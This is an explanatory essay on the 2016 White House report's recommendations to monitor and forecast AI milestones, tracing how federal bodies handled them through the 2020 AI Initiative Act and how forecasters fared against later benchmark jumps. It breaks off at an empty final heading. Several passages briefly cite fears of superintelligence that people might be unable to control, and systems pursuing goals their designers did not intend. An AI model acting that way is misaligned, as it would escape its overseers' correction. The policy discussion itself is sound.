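# The 2016 White House recommendation to monitor and forecast AI milestones

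## What the 2016 report asked for, and why

President Barack Obama's White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report covers the state of artificial intelligence (AI) at the time, its uses in government and business, and the policy questions it raised. Most of the report's 23 recommendations deal with matters such as research funding, self-driving cars, drones, training for AI workers and fairness in criminal justice. Recommendations 10, 11 and 12 deal with how the government would find out how far AI had come, at home and abroad, and whether a large advance was close. Their central idea is the milestone, an observable achievement in AI that marks or foreshadows a large gain in capability.

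Two White House bodies were responsible for the report. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and led the administration's work on AI in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across the federal agencies through committees of agency officials. In May 2016 the NSTC chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the Subcommittee), which developed the report. In machine learning, the approach behind most recent AI, a program derives its rules from data instead of having programmers write them.

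Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the Subcommittee. Its members included twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices, among them the National Security Council. Some members, such as the Social Security Administration, had an obvious interest in using AI but no history of tracking it. Others were intelligence bodies (the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence), so the Subcommittee could in principle draw on secret as well as public information about AI work abroad.

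### Where the task came from

The plan to monitor milestones predates the report. When Felten announced the Subcommittee on 3 May 2016, he said it would monitor advances and "technology milestones" in the federal government, in the private sector and internationally. His statement appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). The Subcommittee had not yet met, and OSTP had not yet sought public input.

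OSTP then consulted the public. Between 24 May and 7 July it held five workshops with universities and professional bodies, in Seattle, Washington, DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, on subjects from law to safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended in person. At the workshops and the meetings around them, officials asked researchers how a government could recognise milestones, especially any that meant General AI might be approaching. The report uses "General AI" for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and "Narrow AI" for systems that handle one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. The researchers gave three kinds of answer: success at broader tasks, the merging of separate AI methods, and the solution of particular technical problems.

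OSTP also invited written comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on 27 June, with a deadline of 22 July. It repeated the Subcommittee's monitoring duty almost word for word, then listed eleven topics on which OSTP wanted views, including legal questions, research gaps, training data and incentive prizes. How to monitor or forecast AI was not among them. Anyone with ideas about that had to use the eleventh topic, a catch-all for additional information. In September Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses. (Terah Lyons was the Subcommittee's executive secretary.)

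A few of the responses published in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) touch on the subject. Harshit Bhatt, a student, wanted people to get regular short briefings on progress in AI. Without them, Bhatt expected hysteria the first time somebody met a robot out jogging. Parham Sepehri, who gave no affiliation, feared that AI could move too fast for government to regulate. Monitoring might help with that, but Sepehri proposed a law to put AI technology in the public domain. Felten had assigned the monitoring job before any of these people wrote, so the idea looks like OSTP's own.

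### Recommendations 10, 11 and 12

The three recommendations take up five sentences between them. The table sets out their terms.

| | Recommendation 10 | Recommendation 11 | Recommendation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Subcommittee | "The Government", with no agency named | Industry, working with government |
| What they watch | Developments in AI, especially milestones | The state of AI in other countries, especially milestones | General progress in industry, including how likely milestones are to arrive soon |
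| Who hears about it | Senior administration leadership | No recipient named | "Government", with no office named |
| How often | "Regularly" | No interval | No interval |
| Does the public hear? | The Subcommittee should consider it, "when appropriate" | No provision | No provision |

Recommendation 10 is the most specific of the three, but "regularly" could mean every month or every four years. The Subcommittee did set a date in Recommendation 15, which calls for a further report on automation and jobs by the end of 2016. The recommendations came out a hundred days before Obama left office, so the "senior Administration leadership" who were to receive the updates would soon be gone, and the arrangement would last only if the next administration took it up.

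There is a stranger gap in the second sentence of Recommendation 10. The Subcommittee is supposed to update "the list of milestones" as knowledge advances and expert consensus changes, but the report has no such list. It has only the three kinds of answer that researchers gave, with an example of each. Officials may have kept a list internally, or they may not yet have written one; a reader in 2016 could not tell. Without a published list, nobody outside government can check whether a milestone has passed, or whether the people whose job it was to notice did so.

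Recommendation 11 is a single sentence that does not assign the work to anyone, although the Subcommittee's remit already covered international developments and the intelligence agencies among its members were plausible candidates. Recommendation 20 calls for a government strategy on international engagement and a list of AI topics that need "engagement and monitoring", also without naming an agency to draw them up.

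Recommendation 12 relies on voluntary help from companies, but a company that wanted to help would not have known whom to contact. By contrast, Recommendation 7 tells the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing data about vehicles and aircraft. The gap in Recommendation 12 was tolerable in 2016, when commercial laboratories published most of what they found, though the Subcommittee briefly warned that more secrecy would make monitoring harder.

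For practical purposes, the 2016 recommendations committed the government to monitoring AI but not to forecasting it. The National Science and Technology Council did say in its discussion that society would benefit from accurate and timely ways of doing both, and it spoke well of repeated expert surveys, prediction markets and the analysis of trends in publications and patents. None of those methods made it into a recommendation, so no official was assigned to use them. Under Recommendation 10, the Subcommittee has to report only on the present "status of AI". The only request for forecasts is the clause in Recommendation 12 about the likelihood of milestones "being reached soon", and those forecasts were to come from companies. Companies know their own projects best, but they also have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and play it down to regulators. Nobody in government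 had the task of comparing their estimates or checking afterwards how accurate they were.

### The case for early warning

The executive summary gives one reason for these recommendations. Because AI is strategically important, the government should follow it worldwide to get "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere", in case US policy has to change in response. This explains Recommendation 11 well enough, but it explains less about why the government should hear from American companies, or why anyone should care about General AI in particular.

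For that there is a longer argument, which the Subcommittee never set out in one place but which a reader can assemble from the report:

1. General AI is probably decades away.
2. That estimate is uncertain.
3. Milestones would show General AI coming.
4. The warning would leave time to act.

The NSTC's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, agreed with what it took to be the private-sector expert consensus that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, OSTP director John Holdren and US chief technology officer Megan Smith called its arrival within 20 years "very unlikely". The grounds were mostly historical. Researchers had spent decades trying to broaden Narrow AI into General AI, with little progress, and each narrow application still seemed to need its own methods.

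The report's own evidence supports the second step, but some of it is hard to reconcile with the first. Expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In one survey of AI researchers, half the respondents thought General AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Anyone who held that view and also agreed with the covering letter would have to place nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040. The Subcommittee tended to be cautious about optimistic forecasts, and recalled that the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it took forty. But between 2011 and 2015, progress was faster than people in the field expected. On a well-known image recognition test, where people get about 5 percent wrong, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent to 3.5 percent over those years.

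The argument is most vulnerable at its third step. The Subcommittee wanted research to identify milestones that could "represent or foreshadow" significant leaps. Only milestones that foreshadow a leap can give early warning, because a milestone that represents a leap is the leap itself and leaves no lead time (the time between a warning and the event it warns of). Early warning also requires good grounds for thinking that one achievement will come before another.

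For the fourth step, the report contains no estimate of how much lead time a milestone would give and no plan for what officials should do when one arrives. A warning is early enough only if it leaves time to respond, and Congress can easily spend several years on a law.

### Watching instead of acting

The recommendation to monitor AI milestones might seem to clash with another passage in the report. The Committee on Technology concluded that fears of superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed human intelligence and that people might be unable to control, "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. It thought prudence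 called for only "some attention" to harmful superintelligence. If policy should be almost the same either way, it is reasonable to ask what purpose a warning would serve.

Obama gave a reason to watch for milestones in a conversation about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. WIRED published it on the day the report came out, as MIT News noted. The relevant part is in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Obama thought General AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. If people could see it coming over three decades, or five, then "our kids, or our grandkids" could work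 out what to do.

The two positions are compatible if the government monitors progress. The claim that policy should be the same either way applies to the near and medium term, and milestones are how a government would learn that this period was ending. A government can reasonably put off a decision about a distant event if it will notice the event getting closer. Otherwise, it is relying on its original estimate. That makes Recommendations 10 to 12 more important to the report's position on superintelligence than their length suggests. Obama's version also assumes a very generous lead time, measured in generations. But the report describes a scenario, which the Subcommittee considered far from certain, in which AI systems design better AI systems and quickly surpass people. In that case, most of the useful warning would have to come before General AI, since there might be little time afterwards.

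### Reactions in 2016

Several organisations had already told OSTP, in response to its request, that such fears were overblown. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should not use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, filed for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to "alarmist narratives" about AI. According to FedScoop, the center wanted OSTP to actively help dispel them, and it counted both mass unemployment and human extinction among the myths.

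Professional societies expressed milder views in the excerpts that MIRI collected. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that victories in narrow contests, such as the board game Go, had given people a false idea of how general the systems were. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought superhuman AI was decades away and might never come, and complained of recurring waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism. Neither view seems to count against monitoring. A government that tracked milestones and published the results could have offered a nervous public something better than reassurance, which is roughly what Koenig wanted.

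Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce objected on more basic grounds. He argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient, which misunderstands what AI is. Nate Soares of MIRI had in effect answered this in his own submission. He wrote that the worry is that a system will pursue its programmed goals all too well when those goals are not quite the ones its designers intended. A system doesn't need to be sentient to do that. On his account, the thing to watch is capability, which milestones measure.

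MIRI called the report "very promising", found its recommendations on General AI reasonable, and quoted its passages on surveys, prediction markets and milestones at length. MIRI had little reason to want more from government at that point. Soares had advised against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI, and had asked for technical safety research instead.

The sharpest criticism came from Bill Hibbard (2016), whose *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* objected to the report's line that many people compare the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He allowed that OSTP had only attributed the comparison to others, and suspected that its staff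 knew better and did not want to alarm anyone. But he argued that the understatement led to weak recommendations. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems around the world, much as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This would have been far more demanding than the monitoring the report recommended, because the government would have examined the systems themselves, whether or not their developers cooperated.

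## Choosing milestones and forecasting when they will arrive

Because no list of milestones was published, the three answers that researchers gave OSTP have to serve as one. In its short history of the field, the National Science and Technology Council called the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, "an early milestone", but that was nineteen years earlier. Deep Blue is a caution for anyone who wants to extend the list. Everyone could see that it had won, but the win gave almost no clue to when General AI would come, because the machine could only play chess.

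### The housecleaning robot

Some researchers expected Narrow AI to widen gradually until a single system could handle broad, loosely defined tasks. Their example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Such a robot would have to work in a home it had never been in, without anyone controlling it.

No robot has done this. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, graded robots on six household tasks, using a five-step scale from early research to full commercial use. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom reached the middle step, "validated in lab", and no task got further. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash were a step lower, and cooking was at the bottom. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots fold T-shirts and shorts successfully 95 percent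 of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75 percent of the time. No robot had shown that it could lift a full bag out of an indoor bin and close it.

Companies are selling robot housecleaning anyway. Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to selected homes in San Francisco in July 2026, at $30 an hour. Its chief executive said current AI cannot fully control such a robot, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A trained operator controls each robot for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. A rival, Gatsby, advertises a service with no live operator for $150 a visit, though Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that a remote worker may take over the harder parts. In Shenzhen, a professional cleaner comes with the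 robot, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026). An official who watched one of these robots vacuum a flat could easily report that the milestone had passed without checking whether a person was controlling it.

A bigger problem with this milestone is that the report defines General AI by cognitive tasks, but a housecleaning robot also needs good hands. Since 2016, AI has broadened mostly in software. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while robots still struggled with trash bags. A government that had waited for the housecleaning robot would have missed most of what happened. General AI as the report defines it could well arrive before the robot does, in which case the milestone would provide no warning.

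### One method in place of several

Other researchers thought AI's separate methods would merge. Their milestone was a single method that could handle a range of applications that had previously needed several methods. They didn't say how wide the range had to be, so readers could disagree about when the milestone was reached.

On a loose reading, researchers had arguably reached this milestone by the end of 2016. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) describes a standard test in which one learning method plays about fifty Atari video games with the same settings throughout. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional game tester scores 100, the best median score in 2016 was about 150. But the developers trained a fresh copy of the program for each game, so no single copy had learned to play them all.

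A stricter reading would require the same method to work across different fields. The best candidate is pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a large and varied body of data and then adapt it to particular jobs. Rivière and Denain write that in language, adapting a pretrained model became better than building a model for each task sometime in the 2010s. They see early signs of the same change in robots that handle objects. Every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a pretrained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with single-task specialists in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Purpose-built systems still do well at simpler commercial work such as warehouse picking. This milestone was therefore arguably reached in language before 2020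 and was being reached in robotics by early 2026.

### Transfer learning

The last group of researchers pointed to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to learn another faster. The Subcommittee gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian, "much more quickly". One possible measure is how much new training the second task needs.

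Pretraining is a form of transfer learning, so in language this milestone and the merging of methods turned out to be largely the same event. Brundage looked for an impressive result in transfer learning at the end of 2017 and concluded there had been none, so if pretrained models overtook specialized models before the decade ended, they probably did so in 2018 or 2019. Chatbots now translate between Chinese and French and write Russian verse without separate training for either task.

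The main obstacle for robots is still transferring what they have learned to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed show a robot doing a practised task in a familiar setting. The best exceptions come from Physical Intelligence. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms.

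Of the three examples, transfer learning is the most plausible early sign of later progress. In language, it came roughly six years before the Olympiad result. But a government would have had to recognise it at the time, and nobody had written down what would count as reaching the milestone.

### The forecasting methods in the report

The Subcommittee mentioned three ways to estimate when a milestone will arrive, and the first was to survey experts repeatedly. It cited *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey that used a short questionnaire to poll four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to the Subcommittee, 80 percent of respondents thought human-level General AI would come eventually. The report's figure for 2040 came from the same survey. Those answers were three or four years old when the White House used them, and they predated much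 of the progress in image recognition that had surprised the field. The Subcommittee considered surveys most valuable when they are repeated often enough to show opinion changing.

It also favoured forecasting tournaments, including prediction markets, where people have a financial incentive to be right. Its example was SciCast, a project for collective forecasting of innovation that Charles Twardy, Robin Hanson and colleagues described in 2014. For trends in papers and patents, it cited a 2014 *Nature* article by Sara Reardon about an American intelligence programme that analysed their language to identify the next big technologies. At least one part of the government therefore already had relevant experience.

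A footnote gives serious caveats about such forecasts. In 2012, Carrie Mullins of the Tauri Group reviewed fifty years of technology forecasts and found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 95 predictions about the timing of AI, made between 1950 and 2012. Most put General AI within the next 20 years, regardless of when they were made. The Subcommittee used this history to warn against optimism, but Mullins's finding applies just as much to the covering letter's view that General AI was very unlikely within 20 years, since that forecast looked twice as far ahead as the point beyond which forecasts had shown little skill.

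### How experts' dates have moved

A survey published in 2018 gave a median date of 2061 for human-level AI, and Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether experts were responding to evidence or just following the old habit of placing General AI 15 to 25 years away. The dates fit either explanation, since 2047 was 24 years away, within the habitual range, but 2061 was 43 years away when it was published, so experts had not always followed the habit.

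The best attempt to settle such questions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started in 2025. It repeatedly surveys the same people, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records on past questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest results on General AI, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that General AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, again 24 years away. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of General AI by 2050.

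The panel's definition is demanding: a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2050 date therefore shouldn't be read as a retreat from 2047. Better evidence of a change of mind comes from a question that the institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

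Panels also have problems with wording. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that one question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no "none of these" option. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after critics found another error, in how it had framed panellists' predictions of the panel's own later verdict. A person's prediction of what a panel will conclude can differ from what that person thinks will happen.

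Officials also should not treat a median forecast as a consensus. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Forecasts for the 2040s cannot be scored yet, but shorter-term ones can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups assigned to results AI systems later achieved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

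| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse. Across all subjects in the tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend line either. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving matters such as the price of hydrogen, so these results don't prove that a trend line would have predicted the jump in AI. They do suggest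 that a government should draw the trend line first and have its experts explain any departure from it.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Officials therefore couldn't correct for underestimation simply by raising every forecast by the same amount.

The forecasts can also be wrong about timing. In 2025 the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The experts had judged such a result more likely than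 not, but anyone who had planned for it to come around 2040 would have been unprepared within a year.

### Scoring a forecast, and rewriting a milestone

At the start of 2017, Brundage published a set of AI forecasts with a probability for each, and a year later he scored them. He gave a 70 percent chance to "something really impressive" in transfer learning during 2017. The Subcommittee had used transfer learning as an example three months before he published, so a forecast under Recommendation 10 might have looked much like this.

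Brundage used the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts that carry probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all the forecasts is the score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Brundage marked the transfer-learning forecast false, so it contributed (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. He had also given a 90 percent chance that no human would beat AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. That forecast came true and contributed (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the miss on transfer learning added as much to his total as 49 successes like the one on AlphaGo.

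Brundage's overall score was 0.22, slightly better than chance. It would have been 0.21 if he had left out a dependent forecast that he had said would not count. All his errors were overestimates of progress, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated it. He did best where he had extended a line on a graph, as with the Atari scores, and worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a topic was. That is a problem for the Subcommittee's interest in counting papers and patents, because a count of transfer-learning papers in 2016 might have measured the same enthusiasm that misled him.

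The transfer-learning forecast may also have been hard to score correctly. Brundage listed several criteria that would be enough for a result to count as "really impressive", including a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, widespread press coverage, or the agreement of seven experts out of ten. But he never listed what would make the forecast false. He asked one specialist, Sebastian Ruder, who thought most experts would see significant progress but would struggle to agree on a single achievement, and suggested calling the forecast a failure. If Ruder had suggested calling it a success, the forecast would have scored 0.09, and the average for the eleven forecasts that counted would have dropped from 0.21 to 0.17.

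A version that somebody else could judge might look like this:

> By 31 December 2017, a team will publish a system that first learns to translate English into Spanish and then matches the best existing system on a second pair of languages, using at most a tenth as many examples of that pair. Judges named in advance will draw the second pair by lot after the first stage of training. The score will be the average of five training runs. The team must report all the data and computing it used, and may use no more than twice the existing system's computing. If the judges have found no such result by 31 January 2018, the forecast is false.

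The exact figures are debatable, but most of the conditions address problems Brundage ran into. The milestone requires five runs because somebody had already beaten his target on one Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a single run that did not repeat reliably. It limits computing because a system called Ape-X passed his target for the median Atari score, with 434 percent, but used far more computing than earlier systems. The best comparable result he knew of with resources similar to theirs was 223 percent. One of his better-worded forecasts was that a program would match an older one with 5 percent of the data, but he and the researcher who helped him had trouble working out how much data the older program had used because the papers did not report it clearly.

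Choosing the languages at random guards against another narrow system like Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess. If a team knew in advance that the test would use Chinese and French, it could build a system for only those languages, which would pass without showing any transfer.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

Even a well-written milestone gives little warning if AI systems go from very poor to excellent scores between two reports. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the interactive environments in its new reasoning test of the same name, and that the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

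That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent. Whether a milestone of "solves ARC-AGI-3" had been reached by November therefore depends on which setup counts. Officials would have had to decide that in March, when a 30-point difference between setups would have seemed unlikely.

The expert panel had a similar experience while its 2026 survey was still open. One question was about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by the hours a human expert needs to do it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,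 so most of the rise expected by the end of the year had already happened.

A yearly report to senior officials would count as "regularly" under Recommendation 10, but it could have missed the entire rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Monthly checks would help, and so would alerting officials at a lower score. To have time to respond before a model matches people on a test like this, officials need to decide in advance what they will do when one scores 10 percent.

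## What the government did with the recommendation, 2016 to 2020

Recommendation 10 required the Subcommittee to keep a list of milestones up to date, report regularly to senior officials, and consider reporting to the public. There is no public trace of a list or regular reports on milestones. The White House published a good deal about AI between 2016 and 2020, but most of it concerned the government's own research and policies.

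### What the charter covered

The Subcommittee's NSTC charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, which left less than ten months for anything the October report asked of it. According to the White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*, the Subcommittee was one of eleven groups under that committee, which was itself under the NSTC. A report for the president's senior staff would presumably have had to pass through both the committee and the NSTC.

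Garris's 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, listed seven functions for the Subcommittee. It was to advise its parent bodies on federal AI work, coordinate the government's own use of AI, support the coordination of federally funded research, and help agencies work together on policy issues such as testing, training and privacy. It was also to bring AI into efforts to diversify the scientific workforce, publish a plan for unclassified research, and report to federal officials on the status of unclassified AI applications in government and on AI development and practice in the private sector.

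Only the reporting duty involves monitoring, and it is narrower than the job Felten had announced three days before the charter took effect. Felten had promised to watch milestones and international developments, but Garris's summary mentions neither. The word "unclassified" also excludes any secret government systems that the Subcommittee's intelligence members knew about. The charter may have contained more detail than Garris's slide. But Garris was still presenting these seven functions after the October report came out, so Recommendation 10 had apparently not changed them.

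In the rest of the talk, Garris mentioned milestones in one line, which repeated the report's phrase about achievements that "represent / foreshadow" leaps in capability. He gave no list of milestones and mentioned no reports to officials. The first item in the Subcommittee's coordination work was to implement the recommendations of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the White House had released alongside the policy report. So the Subcommittee was already focused on research planning by 2017, before the new administration reorganised it.

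One slide contrasts the AI of the day, which learned from thousands of labelled examples and could not transfer knowledge to other tasks, with a future General AI that would learn from a few examples and transfer what it knew. Those two contrasts could have started a list of usable milestones if each had come with a test and a threshold.

Obama's staff completed some of what the report recommended. Garris noted that OSTP published its study of automation and the economy in December 2016, in line with Recommendation 15. Outgoing staff could finish that study because it was a single document, whereas monitoring milestones was an open-ended job.

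### After the change of administration

By the time Garris gave the talk, Felten was no longer a co-chair. Garris shared the role with Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. OSTP was still listed as a co-chairing body, but Garris named nobody from it. The Subcommittee may therefore have lost its most direct link to the White House leaders who were supposed to receive its reports.

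It is unclear whether anyone renewed the charter in July 2017. In June 2018 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks, described the Subcommittee as "recently reconstituted". If the charter had lapsed, the Subcommittee, which was supposed to watch for milestones, did not formally exist for much of the eleven months in between.

The subcommittee was re-established under the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Trump administration set up on 10 May 2018. The Select Committee was made up of the government's most senior research officials. Its leaders were Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, and the directors of the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The committee was senior enough to report AI milestones to the White House leadership easily, but doing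 so was not part of its job.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* gave the committee a different purpose, to improve the "effectiveness and productivity" of federal AI research. Its five functions were to help agencies plan research together, advise on priorities, encourage programmes that would help competitiveness and jobs, open up federal data and computing to outside researchers, and coordinate with other NSTC committees. None of them requires anyone to follow the progress of AI. The 2016 functions had included reporting on private-sector development, but the 2018 charter mentions companies only as partners and as an occasional source of advice. The charter also gave the committee the aim of keeping the United States in the lead. Judging that would seem to require comparing American AI with other countries' AI, but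 nobody was given that job.

The Select Committee first met on 27 June 2018. According to Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018), it made the Subcommittee its "operations and implementation arm", under four new leaders from OSTP, the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy. Members discussed the state of AI research in government, including a new supercomputer at the Energy Department and a new AI centre at the Defense Department. In a sense, this discussion briefed senior officials on the status of AI, but it covered their own agencies' work.

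The second meeting, in November, included a discussion of how to track the implementation of the research plan across the government, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018). Officials would be measuring whether agencies did what the plan called for, not how capable AI had become.

### What survived from 2016

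The new administration continued some of its predecessor's work on AI. At its first meeting, the Select Committee approved a working group on AI research, and NITRD noted that this carried out a recommendation of the 2016 research plan. When the committee asked the public about that plan in September 2018, it received nearly 50 responses, and no respondent proposed dropping any of the plan's seven strategies. The Select Committee kept all seven and added an eighth, on partnerships with the private sector.

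A likely reason is that the research plan suited agencies that already had research budgets and wanted to coordinate their research. Monitoring had no comparable group of supporters. The only body named in Recommendation 10 was a committee with an expiring charter, and no agency would have lost money if monitoring stopped.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) lists the Subcommittee's duties as carrying out tasks from the Select Committee, maintaining the plan, and dealing with policy issues in areas such as testing, standards and education. The phrase "related activities" is broad enough to include milestones, but the plan does not mention them there. Strategy 6 calls for better benchmarks, which a monitoring body would need, but someone would still have to record the scores and alert officials when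 they rose sharply.

The plan's discussion of long-term research also includes a short public account of the state of AI. The Select Committee wrote that much of the field's progress had been in specialised, well-defined tasks, and gave four examples of new capabilities: classifying genetic sequences, managing radio spectrum, interpreting medical images and grading cancers. None of these is a language task, though pretrained models were probably overtaking specialised ones in language at about that time. Officials watching for transfer learning would have had good reason to mention this.

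### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress gave the coordination of AI research a legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The one clear remnant of the 2016 task is in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which requires a committee of outside experts to advise the president on topics including "progress toward artificial general intelligence".

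This is in some ways a better mandate than Recommendation 10, because the law names the recipients (the president and ten congressional committees) and sets a maximum interval between reports. But general AI is half of one of the thirteen topics, and the committee doesn't have to choose or forecast milestones. The table compares the requirement with the other regular AI reporting that the 2019 plan and the Act provided for.

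| Who reports | Subject | How often |
|---|---|---|
| AI research working group | Federal spending on AI research | Every year |
| Interagency committee | Budget of the National AI Initiative | Every year |
| Interagency committee | Strategic plan, with measures of how well agencies carry it out | At least every three years |
| Advisory committee | Thirteen topics, including progress toward General AI | At least every three years |

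Congress would thus hear about AI budgets every year but was guaranteed to hear about AI progress only every three years. That is a very long interval for tracking progress, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose.

The Act partly filled a gap in Recommendation 12, which gave companies no office to contact. It made a new National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office the point of contact for industry to exchange technical information about federal AI activities, but did not require companies to tell the office anything about their own progress. For Recommendation 11, the advisory committee was to compare American investment and competitiveness with other countries'. But the Act gave the Initiative no power to direct intelligence work, so it could not order the intelligence agencies to watch foreign laboratories.

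### Could there be an unpublished list?

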